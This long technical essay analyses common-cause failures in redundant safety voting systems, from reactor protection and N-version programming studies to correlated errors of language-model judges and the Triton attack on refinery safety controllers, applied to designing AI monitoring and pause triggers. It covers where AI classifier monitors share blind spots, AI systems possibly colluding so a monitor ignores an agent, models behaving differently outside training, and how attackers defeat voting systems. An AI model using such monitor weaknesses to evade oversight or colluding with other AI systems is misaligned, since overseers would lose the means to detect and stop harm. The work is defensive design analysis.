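The beta-factor model is the simplest way to include shared failures in the arithmetic. As before, q is the probability that a channel fails to vote in a real emergency. A fraction β (beta) of those failures comes from causes that disable every channel at once. A shared failure therefore has probability βq, and each channel also fails by itself with probability (1 − β)q.

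A missed trip can happen in two ways. Either the shared cause strikes, or it does not and enough channels fail separately:

Probability of a missed trip = βq + (1 − βq) × S

Here S is the earlier formula for missed trips, with (1 − β)q in place of q.

If each channel in a two-out-of-four system misses 1% of emergencies, and 5% of those failures are shared by all four channels, shared failures alone make the system miss 0.05% of emergencies (0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005). Each channel also fails independently 0.95% of the time, and at least three of the four do so together, preventing a trip, about 0.00034% of the time. In total, the system misses about 0.0503% of emergencies, roughly 127 times the 0.0004% it would miss if all failures were independent.

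| Rule | None shared | 1% shared | 5% shared | 10% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2oo3 | 0.0298% | 0.039% | 0.077% | 0.124% |
| 2oo4 | 0.0004% | 0.010% | 0.050% | 0.100% |
| 2oo5 | 0.000005% | 0.010% | 0.050% | 0.100% |

Adding channels cannot bring the rate of missed trips below the rate of shared failures. With 5% of failures shared, moving from 2oo3 to 2oo4 cuts missed trips by only a third, and a fifth channel makes almost no difference. Shared failures also limit the benefit of better instruments. Halving each channel's failure rate would make missed trips about eight times rarer in an independent 2oo4 system, but with 5% shared it only halves them, as would halving the shared fraction.

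The same formula gives the false trip rate if q is the probability that a channel votes falsely. If q is 1% and 5% of those errors are shared, the false trip rate rises from 0.059% to 0.103% under 2oo4 and from 0.0004% to 0.050% under 3oo4. Requiring a third vote therefore reduces false trips by a factor of only about 2, compared with about 150 if the channels were independent.

Eide and colleagues' figures for Westinghouse pressure transmitters give some idea of how large the shared fraction is. Their estimate for at least three of four failing together (2.1 in a million) is about 1.8% of their estimate for a single transmitter failing (1.2 in 10,000). Both estimates rest on so few failures that the true fraction could be several times larger or smaller. If 1.8% applied to the channels in the example above, 2oo4 voting would miss about 0.018% of emergencies, still 45 times the figure for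 independent failures.

The model assumes that a shared failure disables all the redundant components, but Forsmark lost two trains out of four. More detailed versions, such as the alpha-factor model, give separate weights to events that disable two, three or four components. The simpler model overstates the effect of events like Forsmark's, because a two-out-of-four system still works with two good channels. It also ignores timing. Wyman and Johnson noted in *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design* that shared hardware failures are often spread out over time. If corrosion is attacking four sensors, for example, technicians may find the first bad one before the others fail.

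### Shared software

Software gives no such warning. *Development of A Statistical Testing Approach* (Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues, 2017) explains that a software failure comes from a defect present from the start and recurs whenever its triggering conditions do. Four channels running the same program on nearly the same readings are therefore likely to fail together, however well engineers separate their cables and power supplies.

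In the beta-factor model, this means a shared fraction close to 1. Tyrväinen (2022), in *Probabilistic risk assessment studies for digital I&C*, used a value of 1 for most identical software in an imaginary boiling water reactor. The reactor's protection system had two subsystems, each with four divisions and two-out-of-four voting. The subsystems monitored different conditions but had the same design, and failures shared between them dominated the system's contribution to risk. The value is a modelling assumption, since there are very few real failures to estimate it from. If it is right, software that fails 1% of the time in one channel fails in all four channels 1% of the time, so the extra channels give no protection against software failure.

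### Kinds of diversity

*Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (Preckshot, NUREG/CR-6303) describes the NRC's standard way of checking whether a system has enough diversity. The analyst divides the system into blocks, assumes that all identical blocks fail together, and checks whether the remaining blocks can still deal with each accident. The method distinguishes six kinds of diversity.

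| Kind | What differs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The technical approach | An analogue backup for a digital system |
| Equipment | The make or model | Yarway and GE/MAC level gauges at Millstone 1 |
| Functional | The physical action taken | Inserting control rods, or pumping in water containing boron |
| Signal | The quantity measured | Water level and containment pressure |
| Software | The program | Two programs that use different algorithms |
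| Human | The people who do the work | Separate design teams |

These kinds of diversity protect against different causes of failure. A second make of power supply might have survived the surge at Forsmark, whereas separate design teams would have helped only if one of them had thought of a surge that large. Signal diversity was the best protection against the gas in the level gauges, because a pressure sensor in the containment building does not need a reference leg. Experiments can test whether separate teams make different mistakes in software.

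For an AI pause trigger, the signal is probably the most important thing to vary, because one error in a shared activity log could prevent every monitoring program that reads it from raising an alarm.

Many plants put several kinds of diversity into a separate backup, like the smaller Westinghouse system described earlier, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls a diverse actuation system. According to the IAEA's *Criteria for Diverse Actuation Systems for Nuclear Power Plants*, the backup may duplicate only those functions of the main system needed for the more frequent accidents. A rare accident coinciding with a rare shared failure may be too unlikely to justify more equipment. Countries disagree about how much diversity is enough and whether the backup may be digital.

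### The cost of added protection

One objection to adding equipment is that it creates new ways to fail, including new false trips. While designing their repair of the level gauges, engineers at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania realised that if someone closed the wrong valve, the added water supply would pressurise a reference leg (NRC, *Information Notice No. 93-89*, 1993). Every instrument on that leg would then falsely show a low water level and a high reactor pressure. The reactor would trip and all its safety relief valves would open, so it would lose water, which the gauges were meant to prevent.

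The plants dealt with this in different ways. Susquehanna physically disabled the valves. LaSalle, in Illinois, moved the water inlet to the reactor side of the valve, so that closing the valve could no longer pressurise the leg. Dresden and Quad Cities relied on stricter procedures, and their owner had to ask the NRC for a licence amendment because the change made a known kind of accident more likely. LaSalle's solution seems the best, since it removes the hazard and does not depend on anyone remembering a rule.

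A backup system has a similar weakness where it connects to the main one. Tyrväinen also modelled a priority unit, a device that decides which system's command a pump or valve will follow. The priority units contributed most to failure. False stop signals from the main system also mattered, because they could defeat the safety function on their own. If the main system sent no signal, the backup remained in control. A designer can change these results by changing which signals have priority.

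The trade-off can still be a good one. Suppose a 2oo4 system gains a two-channel backup that trips only when both channels vote. In both systems, each channel has a 1% chance of missing a vote and a 1% chance of casting a false one. Within each system, 5% of these errors are shared, but the two systems share none with each other. Adding the backup cuts missed trips from 0.050% to 0.001%, because both systems must now fail. False trips rise from 0.10% to 0.16%, because either system can cause one. For a reactor, the reduction in missed trips is well worth the extra false trips. Even if one in ten of the main system's shared failures also disabled the backup, missed trips would be only 0.006%. The calculation leaves out the priority unit, which is one reason to keep the backup simple.

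### American policy on shared software faults

The NRC settled its basic policy on digital protection systems in 1993. According to a summary by NRC staff, an applicant must assess the proposed system's diversity and analyse each possible common failure for every accident in the plant's safety analysis. If a common failure could disable a safety function, the plant needs a different way to perform that function or another function that gives adequate protection. The control room must also have separate displays and manual controls for the most important safety functions.

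In August 2022 the NRC's staff asked its commissioners to relax this policy. *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Dorman, 2022) proposed letting applicants use risk estimates to decide how much protection a digital system needs, which in some cases might mean no diverse automatic backup. The older approach would remain available, and the staff described the proposal as adding a second path to it. The commissioners approved the change in May 2023 in *SRM-SECY-22-0076* (2023) but kept separate manual controls as part of the policy. A year later the NRC updated its instructions to reviewers in *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024).

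The new path addresses the complaint about needless equipment, since a plant can leave out a backup that would barely reduce the risk. But it requires a believable estimate of how often the software fails, which is hard to get. Chu and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated emergencies through the digital control system of a test loop at an Idaho research reactor and triggered no software defects. With 95% confidence, that result rules out only failure rates above about 3 in 10,000. Engineers would need roughly 150,000 such tests without a failure to show that a digital system is as reliable as the older Westinghouse protection systems, which fail about 2 times per 100,000 demands.

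## Whether separately built detectors fail independently: software experiments and language models

Channels that run the same program share its defects. One remedy is N-version programming, in which separate teams write N programs to the same specification and the programs vote on the result. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention two early uses. The Airbus A310 had two programs controlling its slats and flaps, and Swedish State Railways had two controlling signals around Gothenburg. The signals turned red if the two programs disagreed. The method works well only if the teams make different mistakes, and Knight and Leveson tested whether they do.

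### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simplified missile defence system and agreed not to discuss it with one another. The program had to examine radar echoes, check 15 geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each version then had to pass 200 random tests. Every student got a different set, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program.

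Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs. For each input, they compared each program's 241 results with those of another program, which had already been through several million test cases. They counted any difference as a failure. They estimated that a million inputs this unusual would correspond to about 20 years of real use.

The programs were good. Six never failed, the worst failed 9,656 times, and the average was 702 failures in a million. But they often failed on the same inputs:

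| Programs failing on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

To test independence, Knight and Leveson calculated how many of these overlaps chance alone would produce. If program i fails with probability pᵢ, the chance that no program fails on a given input is P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)...(1 − p₂₇). The chance that exactly one fails, P₁, is the sum of pᵢ × P₀ / (1 − pᵢ) over all the programs. Two or more fail with probability 1 − P₀ − P₁, which comes to about 126 inputs in a million at the measured failure rates. The experiment produced 1,255. The standard deviation for an expected count of 126 is about 11, so the excess was about 100 standard deviations. An excess of 2.33 standard deviations would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

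By these counts, a two-out-of-three vote among randomly chosen programs would still be 19 times as reliable as the average single program, failing on about 37 inputs in a million. If the programs failed independently, it would be more than 600 times as reliable.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. One of their programs failed 231 times because of this. Another failed 37 times, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs. Programs with the same fault did not always fail together. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases, but this fault made two or more programs fail together on only eight inputs.

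### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a pioneer of N-version programming, and three of his former students rejected the experiment. They called the programming process casual, the problem too small and the testing inadequate. In their own later study, six teams wrote a flight control program in six languages. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of them was identical.

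In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA study had counted identical faults, whereas a voting system fails when programs go wrong at the same time. In their own experiment, faults in unrelated parts of two programs sometimes caused failures on the same input. They found no sign that the UCLA group had tested for independence. They also argued that the group's 64-page specification prescribed so many of the algorithms that the six programs had nearly the same design.

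One of the critics, Mark Joseph, objected to the definition of failure. He argued that if two of three programs give different wrong answers, the system does not output a wrong answer, because no two programs agree. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer has also failed. The objection does not apply to a shutdown system, because a channel that should vote to trip can be wrong only by not voting to trip, so any two wrong channels agree.

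The best evidence against the critics came from a NASA project reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Four universities wrote 20 programs using a method similar to UCLA's, and another of the critics, John Kelly, belonged to the group that analysed them. According to Knight and Leveson's reply, that group also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. Three-program voting reduced the average failure rate from 0.6% to 0.02%, which was again a useful improvement but far smaller than the simple formula predicts. Knight and Leveson had claimed no more than this. They never said that N-version programming was worthless, and they acknowledged that their result might not extend to other problems.

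In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. They used the original specification and 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, 48 of which produced programs that passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, 27 of the 48 programs made no errors. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected by chance. The specification required the smallest circle containing three points, but most of the faulty programs calculated the circle passing through all three, which is sometimes larger. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' agents.

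Two-out-of-three voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131. However, one bad program accounted for more than half of all the failures. Without it, the single-program average would have been about 173, so most of the gain came from outvoting that program.

### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, offered an explanation that does not require the teams to influence one another. Some inputs are simply harder than others. Let θ (theta) be the probability that a randomly chosen team's program fails on a particular input. The average of θ over all inputs is the failure rate of a typical program. Two separately written programs both fail on that input with probability θ², so over all inputs:

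Probability that both fail = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the probability that both programs fail if their failures are independent. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice two programs will fail together more often than that, even if the teams that wrote them never communicate.

If channels tend to miss the same emergencies, voting can lose almost all its benefit. Suppose four alarm channels each miss 1% of emergencies, but all the misses come from a difficult 2% of cases, in which each channel has an independent 50% chance of missing. A two-out-of-four vote fails if at least three channels miss, which happens in 5 of every 16 difficult cases. The system therefore misses 0.625% of emergencies, compared with 0.0004% if the channels failed independently across all emergencies.

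*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the theory to teams that use different methods. Each method then has its own θ, and the variance in the formula becomes a covariance, which measures how much the same inputs tend to be hard for both. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and the pair fails together less often than independent programs would. In boiling water reactors, for example, sudden pressure drops were hard for the level gauges but not for containment pressure sensors.

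A designer cannot use the theory to calculate how much the failures of two particular detectors will overlap. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes the model as essentially conceptual, because the variation in difficulty is so hard to estimate. The only way to measure the overlap is to run both detectors on the same cases.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

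Researchers have tested on a large scale whether language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding agents, fail independently. A channel in an AI pause trigger might well be a language model that reads an agent's activity and classifies it as safe or dangerous. Most of the studies use exam-style questions with known answers.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On 14,042 questions with four options each, pairs drawn from 71 models agreed 60% of the time, whereas choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second set, where most questions had ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

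This baseline is too low, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question would match anyway. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the average pair scored between about 0.09 and 0.17, depending on how differently the two models wrote. The models' wrong answers still match more often than chance after the correction, but by much less than the raw agreement suggests.

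For a yes-or-no alarm it matters less which wrong answer two models choose than whether they are wrong on the same cases. Studies of AI "judges", models that decide which of two answers is better, measure this directly. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ (rho), they carry about as much information as this number of independent judges:

Equivalent independent judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

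Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, calculated it for several panels, using one general test and one about the safety of answers. Their "open" models are small ones that anyone can download.

| Panel | Judges | Equivalent independent judges, general test | Equivalent independent judges, safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five open models, each with two styles of prompt | 10 | 3.75 | 2.95 |
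| Three Gemini models from Google | 3 | 1.64 | 1.82 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 1.41 | 1.37 |
| Six leading models and five open ones | 11 | 3.83 | 3.11 |

GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three competing companies. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56 on the general test and 0.60 on the safety test. At a correlation of 0.56, any number of similar judges would be equivalent to at most about 1.8 independent ones. On the safety test, the three were right 71% of the time on average, but their majority vote was right 68% of the time.

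*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found much the same with nine models from seven families that judged how one sentence relates to another. Together they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges of the same quality. Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct answer, and people disagreed about many of the sentences, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings. But the difficulty of the items, measured by how much people disagreed, explained only 7 to 14% of the shortfall in the panel's accuracy on this test.

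In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among three models on 568 questions, and cites a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Mistakes in the answer key could produce some of the correlation in such studies, because every model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this in a test of numerical estimation. An audit flagged 5.5% of the key's answers as possible mistakes, and removing them hardly changed the result.

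Correlations between pairs can also understate how often a whole group fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), more than twice the 2.3% that a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. The designer of a two-out-of-four trigger would therefore need to measure directly how often three or four channels fail together.

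### Developer, architecture and capability

Using models from different companies reduces shared mistakes only a little. Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 2 to 7 percentage points more often than models from different companies. A shared architecture, the basic design of the network, added about 8 points. On a mixed set of questions, Chen measured error correlations of 0.53 within a model family and 0.46 between families. On a harder set, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.38. In Hossain and colleagues' general test, the correlation between leading models' errors was 0.42 across companies and 0.40 within Google's Gemini family.

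Capability has a more worrying effect. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured it with a score that allows for accuracy:

Similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that each get 90% of yes-or-no questions right would agree 82% of the time by chance. If they agree 91% of the time, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The full version also uses the probability that each model gives to every option. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one only with models in the same group from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions raised the similarity only slightly, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models shared more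 errors, even after allowing for company and architecture.

If the trend continues, replacing each classifier in a trigger with a better one would reduce errors, but a larger share of the remaining errors would be common to all the classifiers. Mixing strong and weak models might help. Hossain and colleagues measured a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open ones, which is why their panel of 11 did best in the table. This panel's majority vote was also the most accurate on the safety test, at 71.3%. But on the general test, the three leading models alone were right more often (93.3% against 91.5%), because the weak models added their own mistakes.

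Tieman and Markou's method could help designers choose models before they have any examples of real emergencies. It uses a file compression program to compare two models' answers to open-ended prompts, because the program saves more space when the texts have patterns in common. On all ten tests, pairs of models whose answers had fewer patterns in common also shared fewer errors, although the relationship was weak.

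A classifier may also resemble the system it is watching. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the answers of 39 others, and each one gave higher grades to models that made mistakes similar to its own, even after controlling for accuracy. If the same bias affects monitoring, a model is a poor channel for watching an agent that runs on the same model.

### Safety techniques with the same weaknesses

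Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, also ask whether the methods developers use to make AI systems safe fail independently. In their example, ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if their failures always coincided.

They compared seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as an AI system that pretends to share its developers' goals. Training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one all fit easily into current practice, and they share nearly all their weaknesses. Other pairs of techniques complemented each other better. Debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, might expose a system that is pretending, whereas methods that read and adjust a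 model's internal activity might not. But those methods resist several conditions that defeat debate. Six of the seven techniques were vulnerable to a model that behaves well in training and differently elsewhere.

Dung and Mai's analysis is theoretical, and they call it exploratory. It does not cover monitoring systems, but two of its conditions would apply to them. AI systems might collude, so that a classifier ignores what an agent is doing. Classifiers trained on the same known incidents could also all fail to recognise a new kind of incident.

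### Four classifiers, or a mixture

When errors are rare, the correlation between two channels is almost the same as the shared fraction in the beta-factor model. By that measure, the AI judges had shared fractions of roughly 20 to 60%, compared with about 2% for the Westinghouse pressure transmitters. The judges made far more errors than a usable alarm could, and nobody knows whether the correlation would be the same if errors were rarer. Still, designers of a trigger made only of AI classifiers should assume a high shared fraction.

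Suppose four classifiers each miss 1% of emergencies and half of those misses are common to all four. A two-out-of-four vote then misses 0.5%, so adding three classifiers has only halved the miss rate of one. Replacing two of the classifiers with channels that do not interpret text, such as power readings and network records, would lower the miss rate to about 0.01%, assuming that these channels also miss 1% of emergencies each and that their misses are independent of each other and of the classifiers' misses.

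Power readings would probably be much worse detectors than that, since an AI agent can do harm without using unusual amounts of electricity. But even if both replacement channels missed one emergency in five, the mixed system would miss only 0.22% of emergencies. Four classifiers would do better only if both replacements missed more than about two in five. As Littlewood and Miller's theory suggests, replacing a good channel with a mediocre one can improve the system if the mediocre one tends to miss different emergencies from the other channels.

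The case for mixing is weaker for false pauses. A large but legitimate computing job could raise both power use and network traffic, so one harmless cause would produce two votes for a pause. Reports from people outside the company would help identify such cases, provided those people had not relied on the same language models to decide what to report.

Requiring fewer votes for a pause is another way to use detectors that often fail together. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so the majority sometimes outvoted a correct minority. A trigger that needed only one or two of 15 votes would act on such a minority, but it would also cause more false pauses.

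Before relying on the channels, a designer could measure how often they miss the same emergency, as Knight and Leveson did, by running every channel on the same staged emergencies. In 1,000 trials, two channels that each miss 1% would probably never miss the same emergency if they were independent. If they shared half their misses, both would miss about five of the same emergencies. The test would not cover kinds of emergency that nobody had thought to stage.

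## The Triton attack on a safety system with three-way voting

Attackers look for weaknesses that can defeat several channels at once, as gas in a level gauge can do by accident. In 2017 intruders reached the safety controllers at Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. Each controller had three processors that voted two out of three, but the voting did not keep out the intruders' code, which investigators named Triton. The plant discovered the intrusion because the code had bugs.

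The controllers, from Schneider Electric's Triconex line, protect a chemical plant in roughly the way a protection system protects a reactor. At Petro Rabigh, some of them monitored the burners and the sulphur recovery unit, where an accident could release hydrogen sulphide, a highly poisonous gas.

### Two unexplained shutdowns

Much of the chronology comes from an indictment that American prosecutors unsealed in March 2022. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* names Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at a Russian defence ministry research institute, and mentions unnamed accomplices. These are allegations, but FireEye, the security company that investigated the attack, had already linked the intrusion to the same institute with high confidence in *TRITON Attribution* (2018). It had no specific proof that the institute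 wrote the malware.

The intruders started in the company's business network in May 2017. According to Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*, they used stolen credentials and a server that stored historical plant data to reach an engineering workstation, a computer that could load programs onto the Triconex controllers. In June they installed an early version of Triton on one controller, and within minutes the safety system shut down part of the plant. Schneider Electric's specialists took the controller to their laboratory and found nothing very unusual, as the trade outlet E&E News reported in 2019, and the plant restarted.

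At 7:43 p.m. on Friday 4 August, six controllers failed together and the plant shut down again. The engineers on duty could see nothing wrong with the process. Two of the investigators told the podcaster Jack Rhysider that the staff traced the fault to someone who had logged in to the workstation remotely and sent unauthorised changes to the controllers. Part of the plant stayed down for more than a week.

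Both shutdowns were false trips, and they were the only visible signs of the attack. A single faulty controller in June looked like an ordinary breakdown, but six failing at once could hardly be a coincidence. A plant that treats every false trip as a nuisance may repair the instrument without discovering the intruder.

The intruders probably did not want a shutdown. The indictment alleges that they designed Triton to make the safety system work unsafely while appearing normal. American officials quoted by the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security pointed out that a disabled safety system does not make a healthy process misbehave, so an accident would also have required some other failure. The intruders might have caused one through the ordinary control system, which they had also broken into. The security firm Midnight Blue (2018) took this as a sign that they meant to cause physical damage,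 but nobody recovered the code that would have done so, and the firm called any account of their final aim speculative.

### Three processors, one altered program

In a Triconex controller, each of the three processors reads the inputs through its own circuits and runs the control program. The processors then compare their data over a fast link. If one processor's value differs from the other two, the controller uses the majority value and corrects that processor. This deals well with a broken circuit or a random error in one processor.

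All three processors run the same control program, however, and engineers load it from the workstation. The intruders used the same route. Midnight Blue explains that the protocol for loading programs did not check who was sending them. If an altered program ignored high pressure, all three processors would receive a correct high reading and still vote to keep the plant running. In the beta-factor model, the shared fraction would be 1, the value Tyrväinen assumed for accidental defects in identical software.

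Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017) reported that Triton exploited no inherent flaw in Schneider Electric's products. The company at first thought the same, then found a flaw in some older versions. The intruders could load a program without this flaw, but they needed it to get from the control program into the firmware, the underlying software that runs the controller.

The processors also compare their programs at intervals, and Midnight Blue reports that the August shutdown followed a failed validation check between the three. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the anomaly to bugs in Triton. *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019), a technical analysis by the American cybersecurity agency CISA with Schneider Electric's help, describes one such bug. Triton would try up to three times to write its program, but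 in tests any attempt after the first made at least one processor fail. This may have happened at the refinery.

When one processor disagrees in a vote, the system outvotes it and keeps running, whereas a failed comparison can shut down the plant. Only the comparison helped at Petro Rabigh, and it would have missed the altered program if that program had loaded cleanly on all three processors, because the copies would have matched. Triton also turned off another self-check, which compares the running firmware with its permanent copy, so its makers had foreseen at least one way of being caught. Schneider Electric told SecurityWeek that the system had "responded appropriately". That fairly describes the shutdown, but the shutdown depended on a mistake by the intruders, which the plant could not have counted on.

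Comparing the controllers' programs with an outside copy would be harder to defeat. The investigators found discrepancies when they checked the programs against the engineers' version. Such a check can reveal a change that is identical in all three processors, unless the intruder has altered the reference copy or the way the controller reports its contents.

### How many channels an attacker needs

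An attacker on a voting system can try to force a false trip or block a real one. In an M-out-of-N system, forcing a trip requires compromising M channels, because M votes are enough to cause one. Blocking a trip requires compromising N − M + 1 channels, because that leaves only M − 1 able to vote. The same number must fail for the system to miss a trip by accident.

| Rule | Channels needed to force a trip | Channels needed to block a trip |
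|---|---|---|
| 1oo2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2oo3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2oo4 | 2 | 3 |
| 3oo4 | 3 | 2 |

The number of channels an attacker must compromise to force a shutdown and the number needed to block one always add up to N + 1, where N is the total number of channels. If N is fixed, raising one number lowers the other by the same amount. Raising both requires more channels. For an attacker to need three break-ins for either aim, the system must have five channels and shut down when three of them vote to.

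The boiling water reactor's "one-out-of-two taken twice" arrangement does worse than 2oo4 by this measure, because an attacker needs only two channels, if they are the right two, to force a shutdown or to prevent one.

Maintenance reduces the number of channels an attacker must break into. In a 2oo4 system, breaking into two channels can block a trip while another is bypassed, and breaking into one can force a trip while another is in trip. An attacker who knows the test schedule can wait for maintenance.

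Ordinary faults can also reduce the number of channels an attacker needs to control. Suppose an attacker controls one channel of a 2oo4 system and can see how the others vote. If each of the other three casts one false vote a year, the attacker can add a second vote to one of these about every four months and cause a trip that looks like bad luck. Faults can also help an attacker block some trips. If each channel misses 1% of emergencies independently, silencing two of the four, one fewer than the table requires, raises the share of emergencies the system misses from 0.0004% to 1.99%, a roughly 5,000-fold increase.

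The table shows only the number of channels, not how hard each one is to corrupt. In a fail-safe system, forcing a trip is often easier than blocking one, because a cut cable counts as a vote to trip. To block a trip, an attacker has to keep a normal-looking signal arriving while the real reading gets worse.

Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, fed old sensor readings to a safety system. Ralph Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) describes an early version that attacked the system protecting the centrifuges from high pressure. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then played them to the protection logic in a loop while it closed valves to raise the pressure. The sensors were working correctly, but their readings no longer reached the logic. All the readings passed through the controller that the malware had infected, so connecting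 more sensors to that controller would not have stopped the attack.

### When one break-in is enough

The forcing and blocking numbers are counts of separate break-ins. At Petro Rabigh, the intruders reached all 18 processors, three in each of six controllers, through one workstation. They needed only one break-in, whereas the table implies 12, two for each controller.

A login can be the shared point of failure. After the plant discovered the attack, its security team changed passwords and began requiring a code sent by text message as well. E&E News reports that the intruders could already edit the company's contact lists, so they changed the phone numbers for some accounts and captured the codes. The code was supposed to be a proof of identity independent of the password, but it depended on contact lists that the intruders controlled.

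A break-in at a supplier can also corrupt all three channels if they take updates from that supplier, even if the plant has given each channel its own network and password. A second indictment, which the Justice Department announced the same day, accuses Russian intelligence officers of hiding malware inside genuine software updates from makers of industrial control equipment. They allegedly used this and other methods to infect more than 17,000 devices in the United States and abroad.

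An attacker will choose the easiest route, so the effort needed to block a trip is the smaller of the total effort to compromise the N − M + 1 easiest channels and the effort to compromise any shared component that controls at least that many. Suppose that breaking into each channel of a 2oo4 system takes three months, and that stealing an administrator's login, which works on all four, takes four months. Separate break-ins would take six months to force a trip and nine to block one, but the attacker could do either in four months with the login. Adding a fifth channel would raise the time to block a trip through separate break-ins to 12 months, but the login would still let the attacker block one in four. The money would be better spent on giving each channel its own administrator.

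Using different makes of controller can also make an attack harder. CISA found in tests that Triton worked only on one model of processor running firmware versions 10.0 to 10.4. Attacking a second make would have required more research and another piece of malware. The protection would be weaker if engineers programmed both makes from the same workstation, because an intruder there could use each maker's own loading software.

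### Voters that have to agree among themselves

The forcing and blocking rule assumes that the vote counter is trustworthy. Each channel sends it one vote, and the worst a corrupted channel can do is send the wrong one. A group of f corrupted channels cannot force a trip if M is at least f + 1, and cannot block one if N − M is at least f. Both conditions can hold only if N is at least 2f + 1. Two-out-of-three voting can therefore tolerate one corrupted channel.

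More voters are needed if they have no trusted counter and must agree by exchanging messages. A corrupted voter can then tell one neighbour to trip and another to keep running. Engineers call this a Byzantine fault, after *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease. In the paper, generals have to agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them are traitors. The loyal generals must all follow the same plan, which must be the commander's if the commander is loyal. Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved that with ordinary messages this requires at least 3f + 1 generals for f traitors, or four for one traitor.

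The case of a commander and two lieutenants shows why three are too few. Suppose the first lieutenant receives the order "attack", but the second reports having received "retreat". The first can't tell whether the commander sent contradictory orders or the second lieutenant is lying. If lieutenants always obey the order they received, a treacherous commander can make one attack and the other retreat, but if they don't, a treacherous lieutenant can make a loyal one disobey a loyal commander. With a third lieutenant, each can compare three versions of the order and follow the majority.

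Signed messages remove this limit. If nobody can forge or alter a signed order, the second lieutenant cannot invent one, and a commander who signs two different orders leaves proof of the contradiction. The loyal generals can then agree no matter how many traitors there are.

The Westinghouse reactor system largely avoids the problem. A faulty channel could vote to trip in one train and not in the other, but either train can drop the control rods, so the two don't have to agree. The theorem is relevant to a Triconex controller because its three processors exchange data. If their messages are unsigned, they cannot guarantee agreement when one processor sends different values to the other two. A fourth processor would have met the theorem's requirement, but Triton put the same altered program on all three processors, and the fourth would have received it too.

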